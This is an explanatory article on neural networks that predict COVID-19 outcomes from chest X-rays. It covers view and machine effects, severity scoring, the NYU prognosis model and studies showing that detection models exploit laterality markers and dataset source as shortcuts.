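# Chest X-ray models for COVID-19 prognosis: accuracy, shortcut learning and site effects

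## How a chest X-ray is taken and how a model predicts an outcome from it

To take a chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, a machine sends X-rays through the body and a detector on the far side records how much of the beam arrives. Healthy lungs look dark because they are full of air, while bone, the heart and fluid look pale. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained neural networks to predict from this image what would happen to a patient already known to have the disease, usually whether the patient would need a ventilator or intensive care, or would die. These networks are called prognosis models, whereas detection models predict whether a patient has COVID-19 at all. The dispute over prognosis models is about which parts of the image they respond to, because the machine, the patient's posture and the hospital's software affect the image as well as the lungs.

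### COVID-19 on the film, and the wish for early warning

Pneumonia makes parts of the lung look paler on an X-ray. Vespro, Andrisani and colleagues (2020), in *Chest X-ray findings in a large cohort of 1117 patients*, reviewed the first films of infected patients who came to four hospitals in Lombardy between 22 February and 18 March 2020. Radiologists saw signs of pneumonia in 80.3% of them. Of these abnormal films, 66.1% showed ground-glass opacity, a haze that blurs the edges of blood vessels, 45.3% showed a net-like pattern of fine lines, and 23.8% showed consolidation, a denser white that hides the vessels. Many films showed more than one pattern. The changes were mostly in the outer, middle and lower parts of the lungs, and about three quarters of cases had them on both sides. Among 382 patients who had a second film, typically four days later, the share with consolidation rose from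 26% to 53%. Doctors ordered second films when they saw a clinical reason to, so the rise describes those patients rather than the whole group.

A chest X-ray can also look normal early in the illness. The literature review *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia* reports that visible changes peak 10 to 12 days after symptoms begin.

Emergency department staff in 2020 had more patients than they could watch closely, and they wanted to know which ones would get worse. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a prognosis model built for this purpose at NYU Langone Health in New York. Its proposed uses were sorting patients on arrival, warning the staff who manage beds, and allocating scarce resources. Chest X-rays suited the task because they cost less than CT scans, give a lower dose of radiation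 and carry less risk of contaminating equipment, and because hospitals were already taking them from most COVID-19 patients. But doctors lacked a good account of which patterns on an X-ray predict deterioration. Shamout and colleagues show the X-ray of a 74-year-old man who needed a breathing tube after 24 hours, though his lungs looked less diseased than those of two patients who deteriorated later.

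### Views, machines and markers

In the preferred view, called PA (back-to-front), the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the X-ray beam enters through the back. A patient too ill to stand sits or lies with the detector behind the back, and the beam enters from the front. This is called the AP (front-to-back) view. Most AP images of very sick patients are portable radiographs, taken with a mobile machine that a radiographer wheels to the bed.

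PA and AP films of the same person look different. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives three reasons why the heart looks bigger on a bedside AP film: it sits near the front of the chest, so a beam from the front casts a wider shadow; the X-ray source is closer; and a sick patient often cannot take or hold a full breath. *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* notes that the shoulder blades lie over the upper lungs in an AP film. According to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, lying down diverts blood towards the tops of the lungs, which is normal on a film taken lying down but abnormal on a PA film. Lying down also makes fluid around the lung hard to tell from disease within it.

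An AP film can therefore make the same chest look more diseased than a PA film would. But patients who get AP films are usually sicker, so the two effects are hard to separate. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, compared 44,805 AP films with 67,299 PA films in ChestX-ray14, a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health that predates the pandemic. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of being labeled "consolidation" were 3.27 times as high for AP films as for PA films. The dataset does not record how ill each patient was, so Yayan could not determine how much of this difference comes from the technique and how much from illness.

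The view and the machine also tend to change together. *Serum LDH*, a study of children with COVID-19, describes a department that took AP films at 100 cm with Shimadzu equipment and PA films at 180 cm with Philips equipment. In the Lombardy study, most films came from portable machines, and each of the four hospitals had its own combination of machine models.

Radiographers also place a letter, usually L or R, at the edge of the image to show the patient's side, and the style of this laterality marker differs between hospitals. An acquisition feature is anything in the image that comes from how it was taken or stored, including view, posture, machine, lettering and cropping. Support devices are the tubes, lines and leads attached to the patient that are visible in the image. They matter a good deal for prognosis because a visible breathing tube reveals the outcome if the model is meant to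 predict whether the patient will need one. Shamout and colleagues therefore removed 187 examinations of patients who already had a breathing tube, and 6,260 more that followed an intubation, an admission to intensive care or another such event.

Some acquisition features are invisible to the eye. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, point to differences in detectors, exposure settings, image shrinking and contrast adjustment, each of which leaves a characteristic pattern of brightness. They trained a network to identify which of four public collections a film came from, using PA views only, and it was right almost every time. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to make the task harder by converting all images to one format and size, cropping them to the lungs and blacking out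 the upper corners, where lettering usually sits. Their best network still scored 99.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false answers, while guessing among the four sources would give about 25%. It scored 99.0% when everything but the heart, the lungs and their main vessels was erased. Cutting the images into patches and shuffling them made little difference, but shuffling individual pixels lowered the score to 62.5%, which suggests that much of the information identifying the source is in fine texture. Some of that information may reflect the patients rather than the equipment, since one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR, contains many intensive-care cases. Neither study concerns COVID-19, but their results make it unlikely that cropping a film to the lungs removes the traces of the hospital it came from.

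### How a network turns a film into a risk

The usual tool is a convolutional neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its early layers slide small filters across the image and record where edges and textures occur. Later layers combine these records into larger patterns, and the last layer adds them up into a single score, z. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted risk:

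p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

No hospital had enough COVID-19 patients in 2020 to set so many weights from scratch. Developers therefore began with pre-training, which means training the network on a large collection of images with other labels. Some used everyday photographs, while Shamout and colleagues used ChestX-ray14, a set of chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Developers then fine-tuned the network by giving it a new last layer and continuing training on the outcome they wanted to predict. The New York study used 5,617 images from 2,943 patients for this step, with labels recording whether the patient was intubated, entered intensive care or died within 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours.

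During training a formula, the cross-entropy loss, penalises each prediction. If y is 1 for a patient who deteriorated and 0 for one who did not, then

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For a patient who deteriorated, a predicted risk of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a predicted risk of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. After each small batch of images, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it.

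The formula contains only the prediction and the outcome, so any feature of the image that brings the two closer will lower the loss, whether or not it relates to the lungs. For example, two hospitals might each supply 100 patients, of whom 30 deteriorate at Hospital A and 10 at Hospital B, and use different typefaces for their laterality markers. A network that gave every patient the overall risk of 0.20 would have an average loss of 0.500. One that used only the typeface, giving 0.30 to A's patients and 0.10 to B's, would have an average loss of 0.468. Training will therefore push the network towards using the typeface unless something else in the image already supplies the same information.

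The typeface in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the sign of disease the model is meant to use, and that may not predict the label elsewhere. The hospital is a confounder, a factor linked to both the image (through its lettering) and the outcome (through its patients or its rules for admission to intensive care). This makes the image and the outcome seem related for a reason other than lung disease.

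A well-documented shortcut in detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is the drain that doctors insert to treat it. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found that a network distinguished X-rays of collapsed lungs from other X-rays with an AUC of 0.85 when the patients with collapsed lungs had drains and 0.77 when they had none. An alert would be most useful for the patients without drains, because they are untreated.

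### AUC, and why detection differs from prognosis

AUC, the usual measure of accuracy in this field, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model assigns risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who later needed a ventilator, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who did not. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

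Where a score takes only two values, yes or no, many pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half. The AUC then reduces to

AUC = 0.5 + (true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

The true positive rate is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the model predicts "yes", and the false positive rate is the same share among patients without the outcome. The formula shows how high an AUC a model can get from a single shortcut. For example, a model could predict "yes" whenever the film has Hospital A's typeface. Of the 40 patients who deteriorated, 30 were at Hospital A, so the true positive rate is 0.75. Of the 160 who did not, 70 were at Hospital A, so the false positive rate is 0.44. The AUC is therefore 0.66, even though the model uses no information from the lungs.

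Recognising a film's source works far better in many detection datasets, because the developers took their positives and negatives from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. If every positive film comes from one source and every negative film from another, a model that recognises the source has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, which gives an AUC of 1.

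This flaw is less severe in a prognosis dataset. Every patient has COVID-19, and every hospital contributes some who recover and some who do not, so site and outcome are only partly linked. If all the patients come from one hospital with one style of lettering, the lettering predicts nothing. Evidence of shortcuts in detection models is therefore weaker evidence of shortcuts in prognosis models. However, posture and view may be a bigger problem for prognosis because they correlate with how ill the patient is, which is close to what the model has to predict.

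### Site effects, calibration and validation

A site effect is a difference between hospitals, in images, patients or outcomes, that changes a model's predictions or its measured accuracy. It can occur without a shortcut. In Lombardy, where the authorities had told people to stay at home until their symptoms were advanced, four in five infected patients had an abnormal film. *Chest X-Ray Findings in COVID-19 Patients Presenting to Primary Care* reports suggestive films in 417 of 2,485 confirmed cases (16.8%) at primary care centres in Qatar. Groups like these differ in case mix (age, illness and severity), so even a model that assessed the lungs without error could score differently on them.

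AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every prediction would make accurate risks too low but leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 20%, about 20% deteriorate. Shamout and colleagues checked calibration by sorting their patients into ten groups by predicted risk and comparing each group's average prediction with the proportion who deteriorated. The two matched well for patients from the same period as the training data. However, the rate of deterioration within 96 hours was 20.3% in their test set and 10.1% when they ran an earlier version of the model silently in the hospital from late May 2020. A model tuned to the higher rate would tend to overstate risk at the lower one. Models that rank patients well are often poorly calibrated.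 Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the image features of MedCLIP, a newer model that had learned from both X-rays and medical text. Their detector of collapsed lungs reached an AUC of 0.84 on ChestX-ray14 but was overconfident.

Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. It cannot detect the typeface shortcut, because the held-out films carry the same typefaces. External validation uses patients from other hospitals, where the lettering is different and the shortcut should fail. A fall in accuracy at those hospitals may mean that the model relied on a shortcut, but a change in case mix can also cause one. Good external accuracy does not rule out shortcuts, because very sick patients have AP films almost everywhere,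 and a model that relied on the view could still predict quite well at other hospitals.

Researchers have explained the accuracy of the prognosis models in three ways. Some hold that the models measure lung disease, since the haze and consolidation on the X-ray show how much lung the patient has lost. Others hold that the models detect the hospital and the machine, so their accuracy reflects which patients went where and will not hold at a new site. A third view is that the models detect features of how the image was taken, and that these features carry clinical information. For example, a portable AP X-ray is taken when staff judge the patient too ill to stand, so a model that detects this has learned something true about the patient, even if it has learned nothing about the lungs.

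## The case that the models read lung disease

Prognosis models may predict outcomes by measuring lung disease, as radiologists do. Pneumonia is the main complication of COVID-19 and is visible on most films of patients ill enough to be in hospital, so a model could in principle rank patients by risk using the lungs alone. Radiologists' visual scores of the lungs predict who will need a ventilator or die, and networks reproduce those scores closely. The network at NYU Langone Health, which learned from outcomes and never from radiologists' scores, predicted deterioration about as well as two chest radiologists did from the same films.

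### Scoring the lungs by eye

A severity score is a number a radiologist gives an X-ray for how much of the lung looks diseased. *BS-Net* (Signoroni, Savardi and colleagues, 2020) describes the Brixia score, which radiologists at a large hospital in Brescia, northern Italy, began using at the start of the pandemic. The radiologist divides each lung into an upper, a middle and a lower zone and rates each zone from 0 to 3. A zone gets 0 if it has no abnormality, 1 if it has only a net-like pattern, 2 if some air sacs have also filled but the net-like pattern still dominates, and 3 if the filled air sacs dominate. The six ratings add up to a total between 0 and 18.

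According to Signoroni and colleagues, earlier studies found that the score helped predict patients' outcomes, and one confirmed this in a large group. A model by Garrafa and colleagues, published in eLife and from one of the main hospitals in northern Italy, predicts death in hospital from age, blood tests and a chest X-ray score. Its AUC was 0.98 in the training group, 0.83 in validation and 0.78 in testing. These figures are for all the inputs together, so they don't show how much the X-ray score contributes.

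*Automated Assessment and Tracking of COVID-19 Pulmonary Disease Severity on Chest Radiographs* (Li, Arun and colleagues, 2020) compared radiologists' scores with outcomes in 468 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The 134 patients who needed a breathing tube or died within three days had higher scores on admission than the others. They were also older, so age may explain part of the difference.

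### Teaching a network the score

The simplest severity network is the one in Cohen, Dao and colleagues (2020), *Predicting COVID-19 Pneumonia Severity on Chest X-ray with Deep Learning*. The team had only 94 images, all PA views, from a public collection with cases from many countries. Two chest radiologists and a trainee scored each image for extent, meaning how much of the lungs was white (0 to 8), and for opacity, meaning how dense the white areas were (0 to 6). The network had already learned to recognise 18 findings from 88,079 films that did not show COVID-19, and the team left its weights as they were. They ran the 94 films through it and fitted a straight line from its outputs to the radiologists' scores. In the best version, COVID-19 films determined only two numbers, a and b:

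predicted extent = a + b × (the network's output for "lung opacity")

The team fitted the line on about half of the films, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The predicted extent had a correlation of 0.80 with the radiologists' scores (1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line) and an average error of 1.14 points. For opacity, the correlation was 0.78 and the average error 0.78 points. Wong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards computer-aided severity assessment via deep neural networks*, trained a network on 396 films to predict the same two quantities. Cohen and colleagues plotted their network's outputs and found that survivors tended to cluster together, as did patients who died. They wrote that nobody could tell from the public data whether the scores reflected clinical outcomes.

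Li and colleagues instead measured severity as a film's distance from normal. They used a Siamese network, which passes two films through identical copies of one network and calculates how far apart the outputs are. The first of two training steps used 161,590 AP films from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford Hospital that contains no COVID-19 cases. This step trained the network to place normal films close together and abnormal films far from normal ones. The team counted a film as abnormal only if it had one of six lung labels, such as consolidation, so a visible tube or an enlarged heart alone did not count.

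The second step used 314 admission films of COVID-19 patients, which radiologists had scored on another scale. For each lung, they rated the extent of the white areas from 0 to 4 and multiplied it by a density of 1 (hazy), 2 (moderate) or 3 (dense). A patient with haze over 30% of one lung (2 × 1) and moderate density over 60% of the other (3 × 2) would score 8 out of a possible 24. Training then adjusted the weights so that the distance D between two films matched the difference between their scores, m₁ and m₂:

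error = (D − |m₁ − m₂|)²

The program scores a new film by measuring its distance from each of 12 normal films and taking the median. Li and colleagues call the result the pulmonary X-ray severity (PXS) score. It correlated with radiologists' scores at 0.86 both in 154 new patients from the same hospital and in 113 patients from a nearby community hospital.

The PXS score also followed changes over time. Among 92 patients with a second film, it rose in 43 of the 44 whom radiologists judged worse and fell in 18 of the 24 whom they judged better. In some patients the score moved by more than a point although radiologists saw no change in the disease. Differences in posture and depth of breath seemed to explain these cases, so the way a film is taken affects the score somewhat.

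BS-Net, the network that Signoroni and colleagues built to predict the Brixia score, has the most elaborate safeguards against irrelevant parts of the image. One part outlines the lungs. A second rotates, shifts and enlarges the image features until the lungs sit in a standard position. The team trained this part on films they had artificially tilted and moved. A mask can then suppress everything outside the lungs. The last part divides the lungs into the six Brixia zones and scores each from 0 to 3. The final version averages the outputs of two networks, one with the mask and one without.

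The team had 4,703 films from one month at the Brescia hospital, each with the score the on-duty radiologist had entered in the patient's record. On about 450 held-out films, BS-Net's total correlated with the radiologist's at 0.86, with an average error of 1.73 points out of 18. Five radiologists then rated 150 of these films, and BS-Net was closer to their consensus than they typically were to one another (an average difference of 1.79 points against 2.59). A consensus is easier to match than a single reader because it is steadier, but BS-Net also differed from the original radiologist alone by an average of 1.85 points. One likely reason is that it learned from dozens of radiologists' scores, so their individual habits would partly cancel out. On 192 public films from other hospitals, the version with the mask differed from a senior radiologist by an average of 2.21 points, compared with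 1.97 for a trainee.

A high correlation with radiologists' scores cannot show which features produced a particular prediction. Signoroni and colleagues also trained a plain network on whole films, with no outline, alignment or mask. It could use the lettering, the tubes and the edges of the film, which were largely unavailable to the version that masked everything outside the lungs. Yet the two agreed with radiologists almost equally well, with correlations of 0.842 for the plain network and 0.845 for the masked one, and average errors of 1.95 and 1.83 points.

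### Why a lung score leaves less room for shortcuts

A network trained to predict death directly can lower its loss by using anything in the image that correlates with death. In a severity-score model, the network learns only to predict the radiologist's score, s, and a sigmoid then converts a + bs into a risk. Only a and b depend on outcomes. A feature that predicts death but is unrelated to the score doesn't help the network lower its loss, so it should have little influence on the predicted risk.

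Predicting a score first protects against differences in how hospitals treat patients, but much less against differences in how ill the patients are. In the example of the two hospitals with different typefaces, suppose that more patients deteriorated at Hospital A than at Hospital B only because A admitted patients to intensive care more readily, and that the lungs were equally diseased, with an average score of 6 at both. The typeface would help a network trained on outcomes but not one trained on scores, whose best prediction without looking at the lungs would be 6 for either typeface. If A's patients had worse lungs, with an average score of 8 against 4 at B, the typeface would help the network trained on scores too. Predicting 8 for A and 4 for B would give a mean squared error 4 points lower than predicting 6 for everyone.

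The PXS score provides the best evidence that a lung score is enough to predict outcomes, because Li and colleagues trained it without using any outcomes. Among the 437 patients without a breathing tube on the first film, the score alone predicted intubation or death within three days with an AUC of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.85). A model can therefore reach an AUC of about 0.8 without learning which hospitals, machines or wards are associated with bad outcomes.

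The result is somewhat less impressive for two reasons. About two thirds of the patients had also supplied X-rays for training the score, which may have made it more accurate for them than it would be for new patients. And of the 134 patients in the full group who needed intubation or died, 76 did so on the day of admission, so for many of them the score reflected a crisis that had already begun.

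Cohen and colleagues found another sign that restricting the network helps. When they fitted the regression to 1,024 internal features instead of the single lung-opacity output, the correlation with radiologists' scores fell from 0.80 to 0.74 for extent and from 0.78 to 0.66 for opacity. They suggested that some of the extra features might stand in for age or sex, or that the model was overfitting. Overfitting alone may explain the drop, since a regression with 1,025 parameters can fit chance patterns in about 47 training films even if none of its features is a shortcut.

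Some shortcuts remain possible even with a lung score. An AP film tends to make the chest look more diseased, so a radiologist may give it a higher score, and a network trained on radiologists' scores will reproduce this bias. A network could also use a breathing tube as a sign of a high score, because patients with tubes usually have worse lungs. The correlation of 0.86 between the PXS score and the radiologists' scores means they share about 74% of their variation (0.86 squared). Much of the rest is probably ordinary disagreement between readers, since the radiologists' scores correlated with one another at only 0.84 to 0.88. Researchers would have to compare the PXS score with the radiologists' own scores in the same patients to find out whether the unshared part also helps predict outcomes.

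In *Tracking and predicting COVID-19 radiological trajectory on chest X-rays using deep learning*, Gourdeau, Potvin and colleagues (2022) predicted whether a radiologist would judge the patient's next film, taken within a week, to be better or worse. Using this change in the lungs as the outcome, instead of death or ventilation, keeps hospitals' treatment decisions out of the label. Their network had learned lung findings from CheXpert and was never trained on COVID-19 films. Simpler algorithms then used its features to separate patients who got worse from those who improved, with an AUC of 0.81 on public images but only 0.66 in intensive-care patients from five Quebec hospitals. All of the Quebec patients were on a ventilator at some point, so they varied less in how ill they were. The drop could mean that lung features are less informative among very sick patients, or that the model had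 partly relied on signs of severe illness that these patients all shared.

### Scoring only the thorax

Enshaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia and severity scoring*, tested a severity network that receives only part of the film. The network predicts a severity score for patients with COVID-19. The system they built also includes a detection model that distinguishes COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias and from normal films, but neither model predicts an outcome.

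A first network outlines the thorax, and the program blanks out everything else. The outline includes the heart and the centre of the chest because the team did not want to lose signs of disease near the heart. The scoring network started with weights from training to trace infected areas on 2,000 public films and 80 of the hospital's own. It was then trained on 808 films taken within three days of a positive test. Four radiologists had scored each film by dividing the lungs into quarters, multiplying extent (0 to 4) by density (0 to 3) in each, and adding the results, for a maximum of 48.

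On held-out films from the same hospital, the predictions correlated with the average of the four radiologists' scores at 0.93, with an average error of 2.35 points. On 86 films from a public collection, the correlation was 0.91, so the network still ordered the patients well, but its scores differed from the radiologist's by an average of 4.95 points, about twice as much. Correlation can stay high when the error doubles because it isn't affected by a constant shift or stretch in the predictions, much as AUC isn't affected by poor calibration.

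A single radiologist, one of the four who produced the training scores, gave the reference scores for the 86 films. One reader's scores are noisier than an average of four, which could account for some of the larger error. A reader who helped define the scale may also agree with the network more than an outsider would. Blanking out the borders removes lettering at the edge of the film but not every trace of the hospital, since Dack and Dai identified the source of a film from the heart, lungs and main vessels alone.

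### Learning from outcomes directly

Shamout and colleagues trained their network directly on patients' outcomes, without an intermediate severity score. They began with 19,957 examinations of 4,722 patients, taken between 3 March and 13 May 2020. After exclusions, they held out 718 patients, with 832 images, for testing. The training images came from both the emergency department and the wards, but the test images came only from the emergency department, where the team intended doctors to use the system.

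The image network, COVID-GMIC, first processes the whole film at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. For each time window, it produces a coarse grid of values between 0 and 1 that estimate how strongly each area indicates deterioration. The program uses these grids to cut out six small patches at full resolution. A second network processes and weights the patches, and a final layer combines them with the whole film to estimate the risk for each window. A penalty on the grid values in the loss pushes the network to rely on a few areas. Nothing in the design restricts those areas to the lungs, so the network had to find any link between lung disease and outcome by itself.

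A separate model, COVID-GBM, handles vital signs, blood tests, age, weight and body mass index. It uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The system then takes a weighted average:

combined risk = λ × image risk + (1 − λ) × clinical risk

The team chose λ, the weight on the image risk, using validation data. For the 96-hour window it was 0.64, so an image risk of 0.50 and a clinical risk of 0.20 would give a combined risk of 0.39.

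The combined system predicted deterioration within 96 hours with an AUC of 0.786 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.830), the figure given in the study's abstract. That result depends partly on the clinical data, which alone reached 0.770. COVID-GMIC alone, using only the images, reached 0.738 (0.695 to 0.785), which is the relevant figure for the dispute about images. Its AUC was lower for shorter windows, at 0.695 for deterioration within 24 hours.

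Shamout and colleagues also trained a version of the image network to predict how risk would build up over eight days. In 71% of pairs of patients who both deteriorated, the patient with the higher predicted risk at 96 hours deteriorated first. This would be expected if the network measured the amount of lung disease, but any feature that becomes more common as patients get sicker would have a similar effect.

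The silent trial used an earlier system of 15 DenseNet-121 networks, a standard design, which received only the X-ray. Between 22 May and 24 June 2020 it processed 375 new examinations, of which 38 preceded a deterioration within 96 hours. Its AUC was 0.717 (0.622 to 0.801), compared with 0.748 on the earlier test data. The team thought changes in patients and treatment during the pandemic might explain the small fall. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 38 deteriorations, but it suggests that the model had not merely fitted the first weeks of the pandemic. The new X-rays came from the same hospital system, so the trial could not show how the model would perform with other machines.

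### Doing as well as radiologists

Shamout and colleagues compared COVID-GMIC with two chest radiologists on 200 test films from different patients, half of whom deteriorated within 96 hours. The radiologists, who had 3 and 17 years of experience, estimated each patient's probability of deterioration without any clinical information. For the 96-hour window, the network's AUC was 0.808 (0.75 to 0.87), while the radiologists scored 0.740 and 0.713 separately and 0.741 (0.678 to 0.809) with their estimates combined. For the 24-hour window, the network and the radiologists' combined estimates both had an AUC of 0.642. Because the confidence intervals overlap and there were only two readers, it is safer to conclude that the network did about as well as the radiologists.

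If the network reads lung disease, its apparent lead at longer windows could come from learning, across thousands of cases, which patterns precede a decline. Doctors in 2020 did not yet know these patterns well. Shamout and colleagues proposed this explanation. If they are right, a network that learns from outcomes has an advantage over a severity score, which includes only the signs radiologists already count. But the network would also do better than the radiologists if it had learned to use something outside the lungs. The radiologists could also see from the film whether a patient had been lying in bed or had leads on the chest, and may have taken this into account.

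The network and the radiologists could also have equal AUCs while ranking different patients highly. Suppose that Ann and Bob deteriorate and Carl and Dina do not. A radiologist who goes by the haze in the lungs ranks them, from highest risk to lowest, Bob, Carl, Ann, Dina. A network that goes by signs that the X-ray was taken at the bedside ranks them Ann, Dina, Bob, Carl. Each places the patient who deteriorates above the one who does not in three of the four possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75, though they disagree about who is in most danger. Shamout and colleagues acknowledged that their models may have overfitted to their own patients and to the particular settings of their imaging machines.

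## The case that the models read the hospital and the machine

A network that has adapted to one hospital's machines can predict well there without having learned much about lungs. The clearest evidence of this comes from detection models. In the most thorough set of experiments, they lost half of their predictive performance on films from other hospitals, and swapping the laterality markers of two films changed the predictions far more than swapping other patches did. Direct evidence about prognosis models is much scarcer. The main argument against them is that they are the same kind of network, trained in the same way on the same kind of film, and so would learn similar shortcuts wherever the data contained them.

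### Recognising a film's source without the lungs

By the spring of 2020, few hospitals had released X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Most developers of detection models took their positive X-rays from one public repository, built from contributions by doctors around the world, and their negative X-rays from older collections. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) tested how well a network could classify such X-rays with the lungs hidden.

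They combined 144 films from the COVID-19 repository with films from three other collections: the US National Institutes of Health's, Stanford's CheXpert, and a set of 5,863 children's films from the website Kaggle. They shrank each film until its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a central square up to 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an older and fairly simple network, to identify which collection each film came from. As far as the records allowed, they put all of a doctor's COVID-19 films in either the training set or the test set, so that the network could not succeed by recognising a hospital it had already seen.

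With the largest square, the AUC for telling any two collections apart ranged from 0.928 to 0.999. Contrast and image proportions were obvious clues, so Maguolo and Nanni also tried evening out the contrast and cropping the films to similar shapes. The AUCs still ranged from 0.921 to 0.997. Despite these high AUCs, the network missed many COVID-19 films. It assigned 88 of the 144 to the right collection before these changes and only 59 after them. The AUCs stayed high largely because it rarely mistook other films for COVID-19 ones.

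Published results for detection models may be inflated because the models recognised which collection a film came from. One early study used 50 positive films from the repository and 50 negative films from the children's set, and reported 98% accuracy. Another team used its own private dataset, which Maguolo and Nanni considered free of this problem, and reached an AUC of 0.80. The two studies also differed in other ways, but the gap is in the direction that source recognition would produce.

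In a further experiment, Maguolo and Nanni kept the lungs hidden, trained the network to separate COVID-19 films from the rest, and took the negative test films from a collection it had never seen. The AUC fell to 0.68 when the unseen collection was the American one, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and 0.36 when it was the children's films. The last figure is worse than guessing, probably because the network had learned to recognise the two negative collections it was trained on and classified anything else as COVID-19, and the children's films differed most from those two. Maguolo and Nanni recommended that anyone reporting a result on the COVID-19 repository also report how well a network can identify the source of the films, to show how much of the accuracy could have come from outside the lungs.

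The experiment shows that the edges of a film contain enough information to identify its source, but not that a network uses this information when the lungs are also visible.

### Half the performance lost at new hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues tested networks that were given the whole film. They followed the methods of published detection studies and built two datasets, each combining COVID-positive films from one repository with negative films from another.

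| Dataset | Repository | COVID-19 status | Films | Patients | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID | Positive | 408 | 262 | Figures in scientific papers and other online sources, many countries |
| I | ChestX-ray14 | Negative | 112,120 | 30,805 | One US hospital |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | Positive | 1,596 | 1,015 | Several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain |
| II | PadChest | Negative | 96,270 | 63,939 | One hospital in the same region |

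The team designed Dataset I to resemble the data used for the published models, and its COVID-positive films come from a later, larger version of the repository that Maguolo and Nanni used. The team expected Dataset II to offer fewer shortcuts because its films came from one region and one research group had published them. Both datasets exclude side views, films of patients lying down and films with no recorded view.

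Their main network, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs, did very well on held-out films from Dataset I but lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. If performance means how far the AUC is above 0.5, the value for pure guessing, an AUC of 0.96, for example, would fall to 0.73. An account of the journal version by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, also reports a halving.

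Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out films from that dataset and poorly on Dataset I. This suggests that the Spanish films weren't simply harder to judge, since a network trained on harder films should have done well on easier ones.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. A very flexible network might be more prone to shortcuts, so they tried AlexNet and a logistic regression that only weighted 1,024 fixed image features. Neither generalized to new hospitals any better. They had trained the main network on 14 other findings alongside COVID-19, but training it on COVID-19 alone did not help either.

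The meaning of "positive" also differed between the datasets. Films from scientific papers probably show visible disease, but the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had clear lungs. The team therefore counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. The difference in labels is thus unlikely to explain the gap, but patients whose films reached a journal may still have had more striking pneumonia than patients in Valencia.

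Chance in training is another possible cause, since the same instructions can produce quite different networks. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that published studies usually gave directions for building a model instead of the model itself. The team therefore trained hundreds of variants, and found that the results depended heavily on the choice of data and little on the choice of network.

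### Swapping the letters and moving the shoulders

A fall in accuracy does not identify the shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues first looked for candidates with saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Because such maps can mislead, the team used two further methods.

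One was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network alters images while another tries to tell the altered images from real ones. Training continues until the altered images are hard to catch. The team's version had two altering networks: G made negative films look positive, and F made positive films look negative. To keep G and F from inventing a new patient each time, the training formula also penalised any failure to get back to the original film x after a round trip:

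cycle error = average of |F(G(x)) − x|

with a matching term for films that started out positive. G made the lungs whiter and F made them darker, as a radiologist would expect. But the networks also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders. When the team gave the altered films to the detection networks, these usually predicted the opposite of what they had predicted before. The detection networks must therefore have depended on something the GAN had changed. Because the GAN changed the lungs and the lettering together, this result alone cannot show which of them mattered more.

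The team got more telling evidence by editing one feature at a time. They swapped the laterality markers on a positive and a negative film and measured the change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the score z that enters the sigmoid. The swap lowered the positive film's log odds by 5.63 and raised the negative film's by 13.85. A fall of 5.63 would take a predicted probability from 99% to 26%, and a rise of 13.85 would take one from 1% to above 99.9%.

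Pasting anything onto a film might disturb a network, if only because the patch has visible edges. As a control, the team exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size between the same two films. They then calculated

p-value = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random exchanges and r is the number with a larger effect than the markers. For the positive film the p-value was 0.001, which means that none of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. For the negative film it was 0.005, so four of them did.

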